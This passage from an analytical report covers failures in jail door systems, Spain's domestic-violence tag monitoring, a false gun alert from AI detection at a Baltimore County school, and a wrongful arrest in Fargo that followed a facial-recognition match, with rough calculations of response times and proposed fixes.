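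Keys could replace the door motors, but not the cameras. The county could have posted officers in the corridors and common areas instead of using cameras, but it didn't have enough of them. Locking everyone in required fewer officers and kept the public safe, but it meant that prisoners spent days in their cells because of an attack on the county's computers. Confinement is the closest a jail can get to a safe state, but it is safe only for a while, and a fire would make it dangerous immediately.

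### How long it takes to open a jail by hand

While the doors were out, Bernalillo's staff had to unlock each cell manually, as SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Locks Down US Prison* noted. An invented example shows how much work that can be. A jail has 500 doors, and an officer needs 30 seconds for each one, including the walk from the last. One officer working alone needs

500 × 30 = 15,000 seconds,

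or four hours and ten minutes. Ten officers can do it in 25 minutes if each has a set of keys, they divide the doors evenly and nobody calls them away.

Twenty-five minutes is far too long in a fire, though it may be fine for letting people out to exercise. The jail would need 84 officers to open all 500 doors in three minutes. Even under New York City's limits of three minutes and ten locks, one officer working alone would have only 18 seconds for each lock.

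Keys are also a poor way to run a normal day. If every prisoner comes out once and goes back once, an officer has to visit each door twice, which takes eight hours and twenty minutes, not counting escorts or supervision. With ordinary staffing, keys can cover medical trips and emergencies in one wing, but perhaps not much more.

The same calculation applies to locking doors. At 30 seconds each, five officers could have locked Montgomery County's 500 doors in 50 minutes, slightly less than the hour it took to fix the computer. This assumes that the doors would have stayed locked once locked by key.

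Losing an officer matters most when there are few to begin with. Going from ten officers to nine adds less than three minutes to the 25 minutes, while going from two to one adds more than two hours. A jail with many unfilled posts may therefore cope during the day but not at night.

### The New Orleans escape

The Orleans Justice Center in New Orleans opened in 2015 and cost $150 million. It has 24 housing units, known as pods, and about 900 cameras. The city's jail has been under a consent decree, a reform agreement enforced by a federal judge, since 2013. Independent monitors report to the court on its progress.

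At 12:22 a.m. on 16 May 2025, cameras recorded prisoners in pod 1D forcing open a sliding cell door, according to the sheriff's office timeline in Michigan Public's *A worker said he'd be 'shanked' if he didn't help* (2025). By 12:43 they were inside a cell with a hole in the wall behind the toilet. By 1 a.m. ten men were running from a loading dock, and about 20 minutes later they climbed the perimeter fence, using blankets to protect themselves from the barbed wire. Cameras had filmed much of the escape, but nobody acted on the footage, and staff discovered the men were missing only at a routine headcount at 8:30 a.m.

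No deputy was assigned to the pod. The sheriff's office said that the civilian employee stationed there had "stepped away briefly for food". It also said that a technician was in the control module, the small control room for the unit, but that the breached wall was out of view, according to Audacy's *Orleans sheriff's office releases video of escape*. Both statements could be true of different moments that night, but the first suggests an absent employee and the second a blind spot in the control room.

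Federal monitors later reported that the employee assigned to the module went to lunch and nobody took over (Paterson, *New Orleans sheriff wants to end federal jail oversight*). If that is right, the rota is more to blame than the employee, because a post with one person and no relief will be empty for part of every shift while that person eats.

### Locks that gave no warning

Cranney's *Inmates jammed New Orleans jail locks with Scrabble tiles* reports that maintenance workers repaired doors and locks about twice a day in the 60 days before the escape. Prisoners stuffed them with objects such as socks and playing cards, and some doors did not lock at all. On 15 May, a worker servicing pod 1C, on the same floor as 1D, wrote that none of the doors would close. CBS News' *New Orleans sheriff says brazen jailbreak was the culmination* notes that Sheriff Susan Hutson, who ran the jail, had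 posted on Instagram about broken locks two days earlier.

These sliding doors sent no signal to the control room when they were jammed. Gary York, a former jail officer, told Cranney that staff could find out only by checking every cell door in person. The jail's architect, Jerry Hebert, defended sliding doors and said he had forbidden the chain-driven type, which has a poor reputation for security. Sliding doors are still common in American jails, but without a signal they depend on constant checks by staff, so they are a bad match for an understaffed jail.

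Jails outside New Orleans have also had faulty locks. In November 2026 the sheriff of Rutherford County, Tennessee, reported 21 or 22 faulty locks in his jail after a security sweep, according to NewsChannel 5's *Rutherford County sheriff seeks emergency funding to fix faulty jail locks* (2026). His deputy chief said that staff had last done such a sweep in 2017. Prisoners had also escaped that year because some doors were not locking properly.

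### The rounds that nobody made

Although the door sent no signal and no officer was in the pod, an officer making rounds could still have caught the men. Policy required a visual check of every prisoner at least every 30 minutes in ordinary pods and every 15 minutes in special management pods. The men took about 38 minutes to get from the first door to the loading dock, so at least one check would have fallen within that time if officers had kept to the schedule.

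Staff did 2,700 of the 9,072 checks required in the week of the escape (30%), according to a state audit published in April 2026 and reported in WBRZ's *State audit claims New Orleans Parish Sheriff's Office's failures contributed*. Staff also left pod 1D's separate inspection form, which covers broken or missing equipment, blank for both shifts on 15 May and the first shift on 16 May.

The 30% average makes the night sound less bad than it was. Fifteen checks were due between 1 a.m. and 8:30. If each had an independent 30% chance of taking place, the probability that all 15 would be missed was

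0.7¹⁵ ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. The missed checks were probably not spread evenly, then, but concentrated in certain pods and at certain hours. The monitors had found that staff generally checked cell by cell only during the count, once in each 12-hour shift, as reported by Cranney and Myers, in *Mass escape puts spotlight on New Orleans jail leadership, systemic breakdowns*.

The jail's records also hid the problem. An audit in 2024 found that the day shift had performed only 15% of the checks it claimed, and the night shift 7%, but a supervisor reading the records would have thought officers were making their rounds. Two years before the escape, the monitors had caught staff falsifying suicide-watch records and had called the jail dangerously understaffed, according to WWNO's *Orleans jail monitors find falsified records, understaffing at facility* (2023).

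### Too few people, or too little management

Hutson told CBS News in August 2025 that the jail was 60% staffed. It had been 45% staffed when voters first elected her in 2021. But WBRZ reports that the number of prisoners rose by 46.6% between January 2022 and December 2025, while the number of staff who watched them rose by only 2.6%, so each staff member had about 43% more prisoners to watch. Hutson said that her staff could adequately supervise around 900 people, and shortly after the escape the jail held about 1,300.

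A court order requires at least one deputy or recruit on each housing unit. Staffing 24 units around the clock takes 24 × 168 = 4,032 hours a week, or 101 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, sickness or lunch breaks. If 40% of those jobs are vacant and the vacancies fall evenly, only about 14 units are staffed at any moment. Remotely controlled doors make it possible to keep the other ten running. The monitors reported that deputies in New Orleans covered two or more units "more often than not".

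The monitors did not accept this as a full explanation. Newsday (2025) quotes them as writing that neither a lack of staff nor of training was "an acceptable excuse" for failing to follow policy. A rough estimate supports them. If each check takes five minutes, an invented figure, the 9,072 weekly checks take 756 hours, which would require four or five officers making rounds at all times. A jail that cannot put a deputy in every pod might still be able to staff a roving team of that size.

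The job would be unpleasant. Prisoners attacked, threatened or harassed staff about three times a week, and an officer who enters an unsupervised pod alone is taking a risk. The staff shortage was real, but it does not explain why staff recorded checks they had not made, or why nobody had arranged cover for a meal.

Hutson argued that the city council had refused her the money for locks and staff. Council members replied that she would not explain how she would spend it. According to court records cited by Newsday, the number of "internal escapes", in which prisoners left their assigned areas but not the jail, had risen sharply over two years.

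The formal warnings were also slow. The Independent Monitors' *Compliance Report #21* (2025) describes the jail as of 30 September 2024 but reached the court on 27 May 2025, eleven days after the escape. It repeated earlier findings, so a faster report might not have changed anything. But a manager who relied on these reports to spot empty pods would have had information nearly eight months old.

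### Inside help and tampering

Some of what went wrong that night was due to tampering rather than a failure of the jail's systems. The sheriff's office found that someone had cut at least one of the steel bars protecting the plumbing, apparently with a tool. Prisoners had also been deliberately jamming locks for months, although a lock that can be jammed without anyone in the control room noticing is badly designed.

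Sterling Williams, a jail maintenance worker, also helped the prisoners, knowingly or not, by turning off the water to the cell with the hole. He told investigators that one of the prisoners had threatened to stab him if he refused, according to an affidavit described by Michigan Public. According to the same affidavit, the cell might have flooded and drawn attention if the water had been on when the men disconnected the plumbing.

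Prosecutors first charged Williams with ten counts of being a principal to simple escape and one of malfeasance, according to the Louisiana Department of Justice's *Attorney General Murrill announces arrest of jail employee*. In October 2026 he pleaded guilty to malfeasance alone and received two and a half years in prison, with another two and a half suspended, according to ABC News' *New Orleans jail worker gets 2.5 years in prison* (2026). His lawyer said that Williams had been dealing with a clogged toilet and did not know about the plan, but admitted that he should have had a work order first. Requiring a work order could have helped if a second person had to review the request, because that person might have asked why a prisoner wanted the water off.

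Hutson called the escape an "inside job" and said that nobody could get out of the building without help. The men may have needed help to get through the wall, but that does not explain why all ten could be gone for more than seven hours before anyone noticed. Missed checks by jail staff would be enough to explain the delay. By August 2025, police had arrested more than a dozen people on accusations of aiding the escape, and Williams was the only jail employee among them.

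### Prosecutions and repairs

Officers recaptured eight of the men within ten days and the last after about five months. All ten face charges of aggravated escape, and their trial is set for April 2027.

In April 2026 a special grand jury indicted Hutson on 30 counts, including malfeasance, obstruction of justice and filing or maintaining false public records, and her chief financial officer, Bianka Brown, on 20 similar counts. Prosecutors do not accuse Hutson of helping the prisoners. The state attorney general, Liz Murrill, said that Hutson's failure to take "even minimal precautions" enabled the escape, according to Romine and Sayers (2026), in *Orleans Parish sheriff and CFO indicted after last year's jail escape*.

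Both women have pleaded not guilty. Police1's *Ex-La. sheriff* (2026) reports that Hutson's defence has complained that the indictment leaves her facing "trial by ambush", while prosecutors say her lawyers can file motions to get specifics. The courts have not yet decided whether mismanaging the jail's safeguards was a crime in this case. But the charges at least draw attention to the people who set the rota as well as the employee who went to lunch.

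The jail chose new locks with a light on each door that glows green when the door is properly locked and red when it is open or jammed. The lights can be connected to a control panel. Officials estimated that replacing the locks would cost $5.2 million, though Hutson's figure of $500,000 a pod would come to $12 million. The state approved $15 million in bonds for security upgrades.

Progress was hard to follow at first. In August 2025 a spokesperson for the sheriff's office told Cranney that two of the 24 pods had the new locks. Three months later Murrill knew of only one, according to Axios' *Unclear what's changed since New Orleans' historic jailbreak*. By July 2026 the federal monitors were reporting significant progress, in a report on the second half of 2025.

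The new locks would have made the escape harder, and a red light at 12:22 a.m. could have brought help in time if someone had been at the panel to see it. The monitors found in the same report that staffing on nights and weekends was still dangerous and that staff left prisoners unsupervised for hours. They also found that the jail fully complied with 40% of the decree's provisions, down from 67% in 2020. Michelle Woodfork, who defeated Hutson and took over as sheriff in May 2026, wants to end federal oversight within a year.

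It is also difficult to tell whether the jail has become less violent. It recorded 488 assaults between prisoners in 2025, down from 735 in 2024. But a cyberattack in October 2025 forced deputies to write their reports by hand, and the monitors thought it "very likely" that the drop came from underreporting.

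## Electronic tags when monitoring stops

An electronic tag cannot physically hold anyone, unlike a jail, whose walls still hold most of the prisoners when the control panel fails. A tag works because the wearer expects somebody to see where he goes and to send the police if he breaks the rules. If the monitoring stops, the people who rely on the tag lose their protection, even though he is still wearing it.

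MPR News' *AP Impact* (2013) describes two main types of tag. Radio-frequency tags raise an alert when the wearer strays from a fixed place, such as his home. GPS tags track him around town and can either raise alerts in real time or store his movements for officers to review later. Stored movements can help prove that the wearer broke a court order, but warning the person he is approaching requires a real-time alert.

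### From the bracelet to the police

Since 2009 Spain has used location tags to keep men accused or convicted of domestic violence away from their victims, and it has since extended them to sexual violence. The system and its control centre share the name Cometa. Ministerio de Igualdad's *Protocolo de actuación del sistema de seguimiento por medios telemáticos*, the equality ministry's rulebook, explains how the parts fit together:

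1. The man wears a bracelet on his wrist or ankle and carries a smartphone. A Bluetooth signal between the two confirms that he has the phone with him.
2. His phone finds its position, mainly from satellites, and sends it over the mobile network. The woman carries a phone that does the same.
3. Cometa's computers compare the two positions with each other and with the places he may not go near, such as her home.
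4. If he is about to enter a forbidden zone, staff phone him to prevent it. If he goes in, they phone the police and the woman.
5. The police start a protection operation, and Cometa keeps giving them his location.

The ministry recommends an exclusion distance of at least 500 metres. A man walking at 5 km/h covers that in six minutes, so staff and police have about that long to reach the woman before he does.

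Individual devices have good backups. If the bracelet loses contact with the man's phone, it can find its own position and report it directly to Cometa, and the phones can use the networks of three mobile operators. But all these routes lead to the same control centre, so a failure there disables them all. The protocol requires staff to tell the police and the victim about any serious technical fault, but its examples, such as a broken strap or a flat battery, concern one man's equipment rather than the control centre.

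### Thirteen hours in November 2025

Cometa, which was protecting more than 4,500 women, did not work properly from 4:30 a.m. to 5:25 p.m. on 11 November 2025. Spain's equality minister, Ana Redondo, described the outage to a parliamentary committee eight days later (Congreso de los Diputados, 2025).

She gave two descriptions of the cause. First she read out a statement from Cometa's technical managers. It said that Vodafone, which runs the service with the security firm Securitas, had made a routine cybersecurity change a few days earlier. The change passed its tests, but in live use it slowed the system, and messages carrying people's locations got stuck in queues. Later she said that one of four servers had failed. A load balancer, which spreads work among the servers, had moved the failed server's work to the other three, and they could not handle it. Both descriptions could be true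 if the security change caused the server to fail.

Losing one of four equally loaded servers raises the load on each of the others by a third. The remaining three can carry the extra load only if each normally runs at no more than 75% of its capacity. Cometa was processing over 30 million locations a day and, according to Redondo's second account, did not have that much spare capacity.

Redondo stressed that the locations arrived late rather than not at all. But if a man's position reaches the centre more than six minutes late, he can walk the 500 metres to the woman's door before anyone sees that he has entered the zone.

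Under the contingency plan, Cometa's main step was to notify all the women, the police forces and the officer assigned to each woman, so that the officers could take extra care. According to Redondo, the panic button, phone calls and automatic Bluetooth alerts worked throughout, and the women's safety was never at risk.

The panic button helps a woman who already knows she is in danger. Of the three, only the Bluetooth alert could detect a man she had not seen, because her phone can pick up the signal from his devices without the control centre. Its range is at most 200 metres in ideal conditions, which leaves her less than two and a half minutes if he is walking. Under the protocol, the phone alerts Cometa, but alerting the woman herself is optional. El Periódico's *Las nuevas pulseras antimaltrato serán tobilleras, menos manipulables y con mejor geolocalización* (2026) reports that in January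 2026 the government presented Bluetooth detection as an additional alert in its next contract. It is therefore doubtful that all the women had this protection during the outage.

Redondo also pointed out that no woman had been harmed, but this is weak evidence that the fallback worked. By her count, men had killed 38 women in gender-based violence in Spain so far that year, or about one every eight and a half days. If the killings occurred at random times, about 94% of thirteen-hour periods would pass without one anywhere in the country, whether or not Cometa was working.

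Opposition members asked how many alerts had gone unanswered. Rocío Aguirre, of the far-right party Vox, cited press reports that the control room learned of the failure only because a frightened user had called a police officer. Redondo said that the protocols had started automatically as soon as Cometa detected the problem. Both could be right, because the protocols would not have started until Cometa detected the problem, however late that was. A log of when the first location arrived late and when the first warning went out would settle the matter.

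### How long it takes to warn everyone

The women could not repair the servers or see that they had failed, so their safety depended on how soon someone told them. Cometa had 4,511 devices installed on 30 September 2025, and Redondo said that more than fifty people worked in the control centre. Suppose that each device protects one woman, that 50 staff do nothing but make calls, and that every woman answers at the first attempt. At five minutes a call, the work takes

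4,511 × 5 ÷ 50 ≈ 451 minutes,

or about seven and a half hours. If the staff had started at 4:30 a.m., they would have finished at noon. If they also made a separate five-minute call to the police about each woman, they would need 15 hours, two more than the outage lasted.

These assumptions are generous, because there may be far fewer than 50 people on duty before dawn, and some of them have to respond to panic-button alerts. With ten callers, warning just the women would take more than 37 hours. Phoning people one at a time, like opening cells by key, is a practical fallback for a few cases but not for thousands.

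An automatic message can reach everyone in minutes, but a woman who is asleep may not see it. A better plan would be to send the message first and then phone the women in greatest danger. Fifty staff could call 500 of them in 50 minutes. The message should also travel by a route that doesn't depend on Cometa's servers, so the same fault can't block it.

A warning also has to lead to some protection. A woman can stay indoors or go to a friend's house, but she may need an officer nearby. Aguirre told the committee that many places have one officer for every hundred women. Police were following more than 104,000 women in VioGén, the risk-assessment system, and about 4% of them had a Cometa device. If the women with devices were spread evenly, an officer responsible for a hundred women would have to protect about four during an outage, probably at different addresses.

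In Cometa's own data, 87% of users said they felt safer with the device. That is a benefit when the system works, but a woman who trusts it may take fewer precautions, which makes a failure she does not know about especially dangerous.

### The full database at BI Incorporated

A much larger failure happened in the United States in October 2010. BI Incorporated, a Colorado company, monitored tagged people for about 900 government agencies. Fox News' *Data overload block tracking of sex offenders* reports that agencies in 49 states received no notifications about some 16,000 people for about 12 hours. The devices kept transmitting, but the agencies could not view the data, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Electronic Monitoring of US Offenders Goes Dark for 12 Hours*.

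BI's database had reached its limit of 2.1 billion records. That is close to 2,147,483,647, the largest number a common computer counter can hold, so the system may have run out of record numbers rather than storage space. In The Badger Herald, a student newspaper in Wisconsin, BI's database expert, Len Silverston, also blamed a programming error rather than a lack of memory. He thought it would have been difficult to prevent. BI's spokesman, Jock Waldo, admitted that developers had known about the limit and said the company should have caught the problem. Waldo's view is more convincing, because a program can count records and warn staff long before the database is full. BI raised the limit to more than a trillion records and promised to add such a warning.

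In Wisconsin, where the failure affected about 300 people, officials had police and probation agents hold about 140 sex offenders in local jails until the tracking was working again and staff could confirm where they had been. The devices had kept recording, so officials could check the offenders' movements afterwards. The corrections department was certain that the shutdown had not led anyone to commit a new crime.

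Detention was a stronger restraint than the tag, but it put people in jail because of a contractor's mistake. It worked on a small scale, but if every agency had detained the same proportion as Wisconsin, police would have had to find about 7,500 people and jails would have had to make room for them. In Spain, the equivalent step would mean detaining thousands of men, some still awaiting trial, because a server had failed.

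According to officials, the people wearing BI's tags did not know that tracking had stopped, although the 140 in jail may have guessed. Secrecy preserved some of the deterrent, since people who believe they are being watched have a reason to stay away. Spain was right to warn more than 4,500 women about its outage so that they could take precautions, but doing so meant that the tagged men could also find out.

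### Missing evidence after a change of provider

BI's customers could check people's movements after the failure because they recovered the records. In 2024, Spanish courts could not get some of the older location data they needed as evidence, even though the tags were in use.

Vodafone and Securitas took over Cometa from Telefónica and switched to new devices. When the switch ended on 20 March 2024, the history collected under Telefónica became inaccessible, according to the prosecutors' annual report, as described in Ara's *Gender-based violence*. A man accused of approaching his victim before that date might therefore face trial without the record of where he had been. Prosecutors in Girona, Madrid, Granada and Tenerife were among those who raised the problem.

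The report became public in September 2025 and caused a major political controversy. It said that the failures had led to a "large number" of acquittals for lack of evidence, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Igualdad prorrogará cuatro meses el contrato de las pulseras antimaltrato* (2026). On 18 September, the prosecution service, Fiscalía General del Estado (2025), clarified that courts had reopened the provisionally shelved cases once the data were available again, and that the missing data affected only charges of breaching an order, not the original charges of violence. It added that prosecutors could also use other evidence and that the problem had been over since the end of 2024.

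Redondo told the committee that no data supported the claim about a large number of cases. The ministry had asked prosecutors and the judges' governing council for the judgments and was still waiting. She described a temporary problem in sending data to the courts between June and December 2024, and said that "in most cases" the suspended proceedings could resume.

Acquittals matter more than suspended cases because a court can reopen a provisionally suspended case but usually cannot retry someone after a final acquittal. Without a count of acquittals, the prosecutors' original claim is unproven, but Redondo's missing judgments do not disprove it.

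*El Tribunal de Cuentas detecta "graves deficiencias" en los contratos de pulseras* (Baena, 2026) reports a later, firmer figure from Spain's Court of Auditors, which found that the loss of access had left 123 court requests unanswered. This is not a count of failed prosecutions, since courts may have had other evidence in some of those cases. The auditors blamed the lack of a transition plan in the 2018 and 2021 contracts and said that the ministry did not start coordinating a solution until October 2024. An outgoing provider could prevent this by handing over a complete copy of its records and having its successor answer a few old court requests as a test before the switch.

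### Contracts and penalties

The auditors also found serious deficiencies in the devices and the service during almost all of the contract that began in 2023, although they said these had since been resolved. The deficiencies included location errors that allowed offenders to get close to victims. Those errors are hard to reconcile with Redondo's statement that temporary failures had not put any woman at risk. The ministry replied that the system now works normally.

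Despite these breaches, the ministry imposed only one penalty, according to the auditors. Vodafone paid €25,285 for the November outage, or about €5.60 for each protected woman, under a contract worth €42.6 million. An occasional fine of that size would cost a company less than maintaining much spare server capacity.

In May 2026 the ministry proposed Vodafone and Securitas for the next contract too, as HuffPost's *Igualdad vuelve a elegir a Vodafone y Securitas para gestionar las pulseras* reports. Their bid was cheaper than the rival one and scored higher on technical criteria, which this time included a transition plan. Keeping the same provider also avoids another risky handover. The new terms require tougher devices and at least 2,000 spares, which should reduce everyday faults but would not have helped in November 2025, when the fault was in the servers. They also provide for more control-room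 staff, so phoning everyone would take less time.

The contracts are now part of a criminal investigation. On 12 November 2026, Diario de Navarra's *La Fiscalía Europea y la UCO desatan una operación por posible fraude* (2026) reported that European prosecutors and Spain's Guardia Civil were investigating possible fraud, and that investigators had gone to the offices of the equality ministry and the Court of Auditors.

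## A school gun alert and arrests from facial recognition

When Spain's tags failed, it was difficult to warn everyone who needed to know. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps, acting on a false gun alert that staff had already withdrawn. In Fargo, North Dakota, facial-recognition software led police to the wrong woman. They had months to discover the mistake, but she spent more than five months in custody.

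### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches security camera footage for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that, under the district's procedure, trained staff in its safety department review each alert. They call the police if they validate the alert, and nobody is supposed to do anything more if they cancel it. Principals also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness.

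On the evening of Monday 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was outside the school with friends after football practice. He had finished a bag of Doritos and put it in his pocket, he told The Baltimore Banner. The district's timeline shows what happened next:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety managers and a school safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
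| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen said that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the Doritos bag. He and three other students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. Their complaint alleges that officers forced all four to their knees and handcuffed them, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

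Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to a state inspector general's report described by The Baltimore Banner. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that, according to Omnilert, the cancellation went to everyone who had received the alert. The principal, Kate Smith, missed it after opening a link in the alert's text message, pausing the video and enlarging the image. The inspector general found that a person zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation text. Smith noticed it only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

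The reviewers correctly decided within two minutes that the alert was false, 11 minutes before the principal's call and 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. They had the authority and the time to cancel it, but cancelling it only meant that the safety department would not call the police. Others could still call, and news of the cancellation did not reach the officers who went to the school, even though one of the reviewers worked with the police department.

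### Reviews, retraining and an apology

The district initially said Omnilert had worked as intended, but about a week later it announced retraining. The inspector general then found no racial bias in the software, which had reacted to the position and movement of Allen's hand rather than to the crisp packet. Omnilert had blamed problems with the image, including the lighting on the packet. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes the system is biased against Black people. He also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which cannot be determined by examining the software.

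The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. The inspector general recommended biannual training and a review of how many people receive alerts. He also wanted staff to use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see an alert in the same format. The district agreed. It retrained administrators and police in November 2025 and reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure.

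Changing the display is more promising than retraining, because the principal's mistake began with what her phone showed her. A yearly reminder to check for cancellations may not help someone looking at what appears to be a gun.

In November 2026 Omnilert apologised to the students and said that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled. The district is keeping the system.

### What a cancellation needs

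If Omnilert is right that every recipient got the cancellation, sending it to the same people as the alert is necessary but not enough. Suppose that each of 15 recipients has a 95% chance of reading a cancellation in time. If those chances are independent, the probability that all of them read it is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so more than half the time at least one person would still believe the alert. With five recipients, the probability that all of them read it rises to 77%.

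A better system would also require each recipient to confirm with a tap that they had seen the cancellation, and the reviewers would phone anyone who did not. At Kenwood, three reviewers could have divided 15 names and, at a minute a call, finished by 7:11, six minutes before the principal contacted the school resource officer at 7:17.

When reviewers cancel a gun alert, the image itself should show the cancellation. The students' complaint alleges that the principal sent a screenshot to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to police. A screenshot looks the same after the alert is cancelled. A link to the current alert, with "cancelled" written across the picture, would have shown the reviewers' decision to anyone who opened it.

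Once someone calls the police, the cancellation must also reach people who were not on the list. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of alert notifications at that point, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Reviewers therefore need a direct line to a police dispatcher who can turn officers back. At Kenwood, there were six minutes to do this. The dispatcher should also check with the safety department before sending anyone, because reviewers who think an alert is closed have no reason to check whether officers are on their way.

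A principal may have seen a real gun that the reviewers missed, so a cancellation should not block every later call. The dispatcher can ask whether the caller has seen a weapon or only the alert. If the caller has seen only the alert, the reviewers' decision should stand unless they change it. If there is still doubt, one officer can check without drawing a gun. The district's October 2025 statement promised training and reminders, but did not promise a required acknowledgement or a way to recall officers.

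### The case for gun detection

Missing a real gun can cost many lives. In a press release, Omnilert argued that most school gunmen, including those at Sandy Hook and Uvalde, were outside and visible on camera before they attacked, so an early alert could give staff time to react. That is a vendor's claim, but the possible benefit is large. One district's detection system has identified six real firearms, according to Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*

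If ignoring a real gunman is 1,000 times as bad as sending armed police to a harmless student, then sending them is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real gun is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This is a good reason to review every alert, since a review puts nobody at gunpoint, and to respond when reviewers are unsure. It is a much weaker reason to respond after three people have looked at the picture and found no gun.

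Omnilert failed to detect a hidden gun before a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, Blavity reported. The system cannot detect a gun that is hidden from its cameras, so parents who trust it to catch every weapon are expecting too much of it.

Reliable data on error rates are scarce. Baltimore County staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to the inspector general. That figure does not measure how many guns the system missed or how many of the police calls were justified. Weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, where they found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

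The 1% figure does show how much depends on cancellations. If a district gets 5,000 alerts and reviewers refer 50 to the police, they cancel the other 4,950. If somebody overlooks 1% of those cancellations and calls the police, the number of police responses doubles to about 100, and almost all the extra ones are to false alarms.

Reviewers can also approve a false alert. ZeroEyes, a rival company, has analysts confirm each detection before notifying a school or the police. Its system still sent a Florida middle school into lockdown over a clarinet, Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. ZeroEyes has released little data on its accuracy, and few independent evaluations exist.

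The alert rate of the Evolv scanners in Baltimore city's high schools is a poor guide to that of software that watches cameras, because the scanners screen everyone who comes in. They raise alerts on about 30% of 14,000 morning entries, or some 4,200 a day, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Nearly all are for items such as laptops and cans.

### From a match to a warrant

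In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks in the Fargo area. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, ran the photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI, which compares faces with billions of pictures collected from the internet. The search returned a match to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. West Fargo police shared the lead when Fargo police asked for it, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

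In March 2026, Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the banks' surveillance photos. Checking which picture West Fargo had used would have shown them that even a perfect match might lead to another victim, because a thief can put somebody else's face on a fake ID.

West Fargo detectives decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Their restraint is the best argument for using facial recognition as a source of leads, because their handling of the match did Lipps no harm. Fargo police could have asked why West Fargo had not charged anyone.

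Instead, a Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photo, and she became a suspect, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). The detective's review largely repeated the software's test. If a database covers 100 million people, and one in ten million looks enough like the thief to convince a detective, ten innocent people would pass. Even if the thief is also in the database, and the software is equally likely to return any of the 11, the chance that it has returned the thief is 1/11, or about 9%. A second officer comparing the same faces, as the EU's two-person rule would require, might have agreed with the first.

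Evidence unrelated to Lipps's face would have been far more useful. According to the complaint described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she lived about 1,200 miles away and no witness from the banks had identified her. Her bank records supported her claim that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that the complaint also alleges her build and tattoos differed from those of the woman on video.

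The warrant application was the last check before the arrest. Lipps accuses the detective, Lucas Heck, of presenting her as positively identified and omitting that the match was only a lead. The city and Heck deny this and say that investigators also used other methods, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. If Lipps is right, the court had little chance of catching the mistake. The city admits that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition.

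Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* treats the case as an example of people deferring to software instead of using their own judgement. Automation bias may well have played a part, but the mix-up over the photos is a simpler explanation for part of the detectives' confidence, because they believed the software had matched the woman in the bank.

### One hundred and sixty-three days

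Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. Reports differ on whether she spent five or six months in jail. Vagle dates the dismissal of the charges to 24 December, when she was still in custody in Fargo. That makes 163 days, or just over five months. Lipps says she spent 108 of them in Tennessee, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which leaves 55 in North Dakota.

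The false match may not account for all of her time in jail in Tennessee. According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, Fargo police say Tennessee officers arrested her for a probation violation, and they do not know how much of her detention there was due to it. Gulf News also cites court records showing that part of that time involved unrelated probation violations. This uncertainty does not apply to her 55 days in North Dakota.

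An interview in July could have led police to her bank records, but Lipps says nobody questioned her in Tennessee. The extradition process did not test the case either. She learned she would have to go to North Dakota to fight the charges, according to a report by the news outlet WDAY that forum user rainwall reposted.

She first appeared in court there on 31 October, but Fargo police say that the detective did not know she was in the state until 5 December. He was the person best placed to re-examine the evidence that had led to her being jailed, and those 35 days passed without his knowing she was there. After her lawyer produced the bank records, the detective, prosecutors and a judge agreed to drop the case. A required acknowledgement would have helped, as with a cancelled gun alert. The jail could notify the detective of an arrest and keep calling until he confirmed that he had reviewed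 the evidence.

Lipps is suing the city and Heck for $10 million, and the court has not yet decided whether they broke the law. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests after facial-recognition matches. That count leaves out undiscovered mistakes and the number of searches police have run, so it does not give an error rate.

Zibolski banned the use of facial-recognition results from other police departments and ordered training for investigators. The department's interim chief told A&E that it has since adopted a formal policy. The ban would have kept the West Fargo match out of the case, but a search of a state database can also return a lookalike. According to Lipps's complaint, West Fargo and the state already prohibited officers from relying exclusively on a match. Officers can satisfy that rule as easily as the EU's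 ban on decisions based solely on a match. A rule requiring evidence that placed the suspect near the crime would have been stricter, and Fargo police have not pointed to any such evidence against Lipps.

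## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

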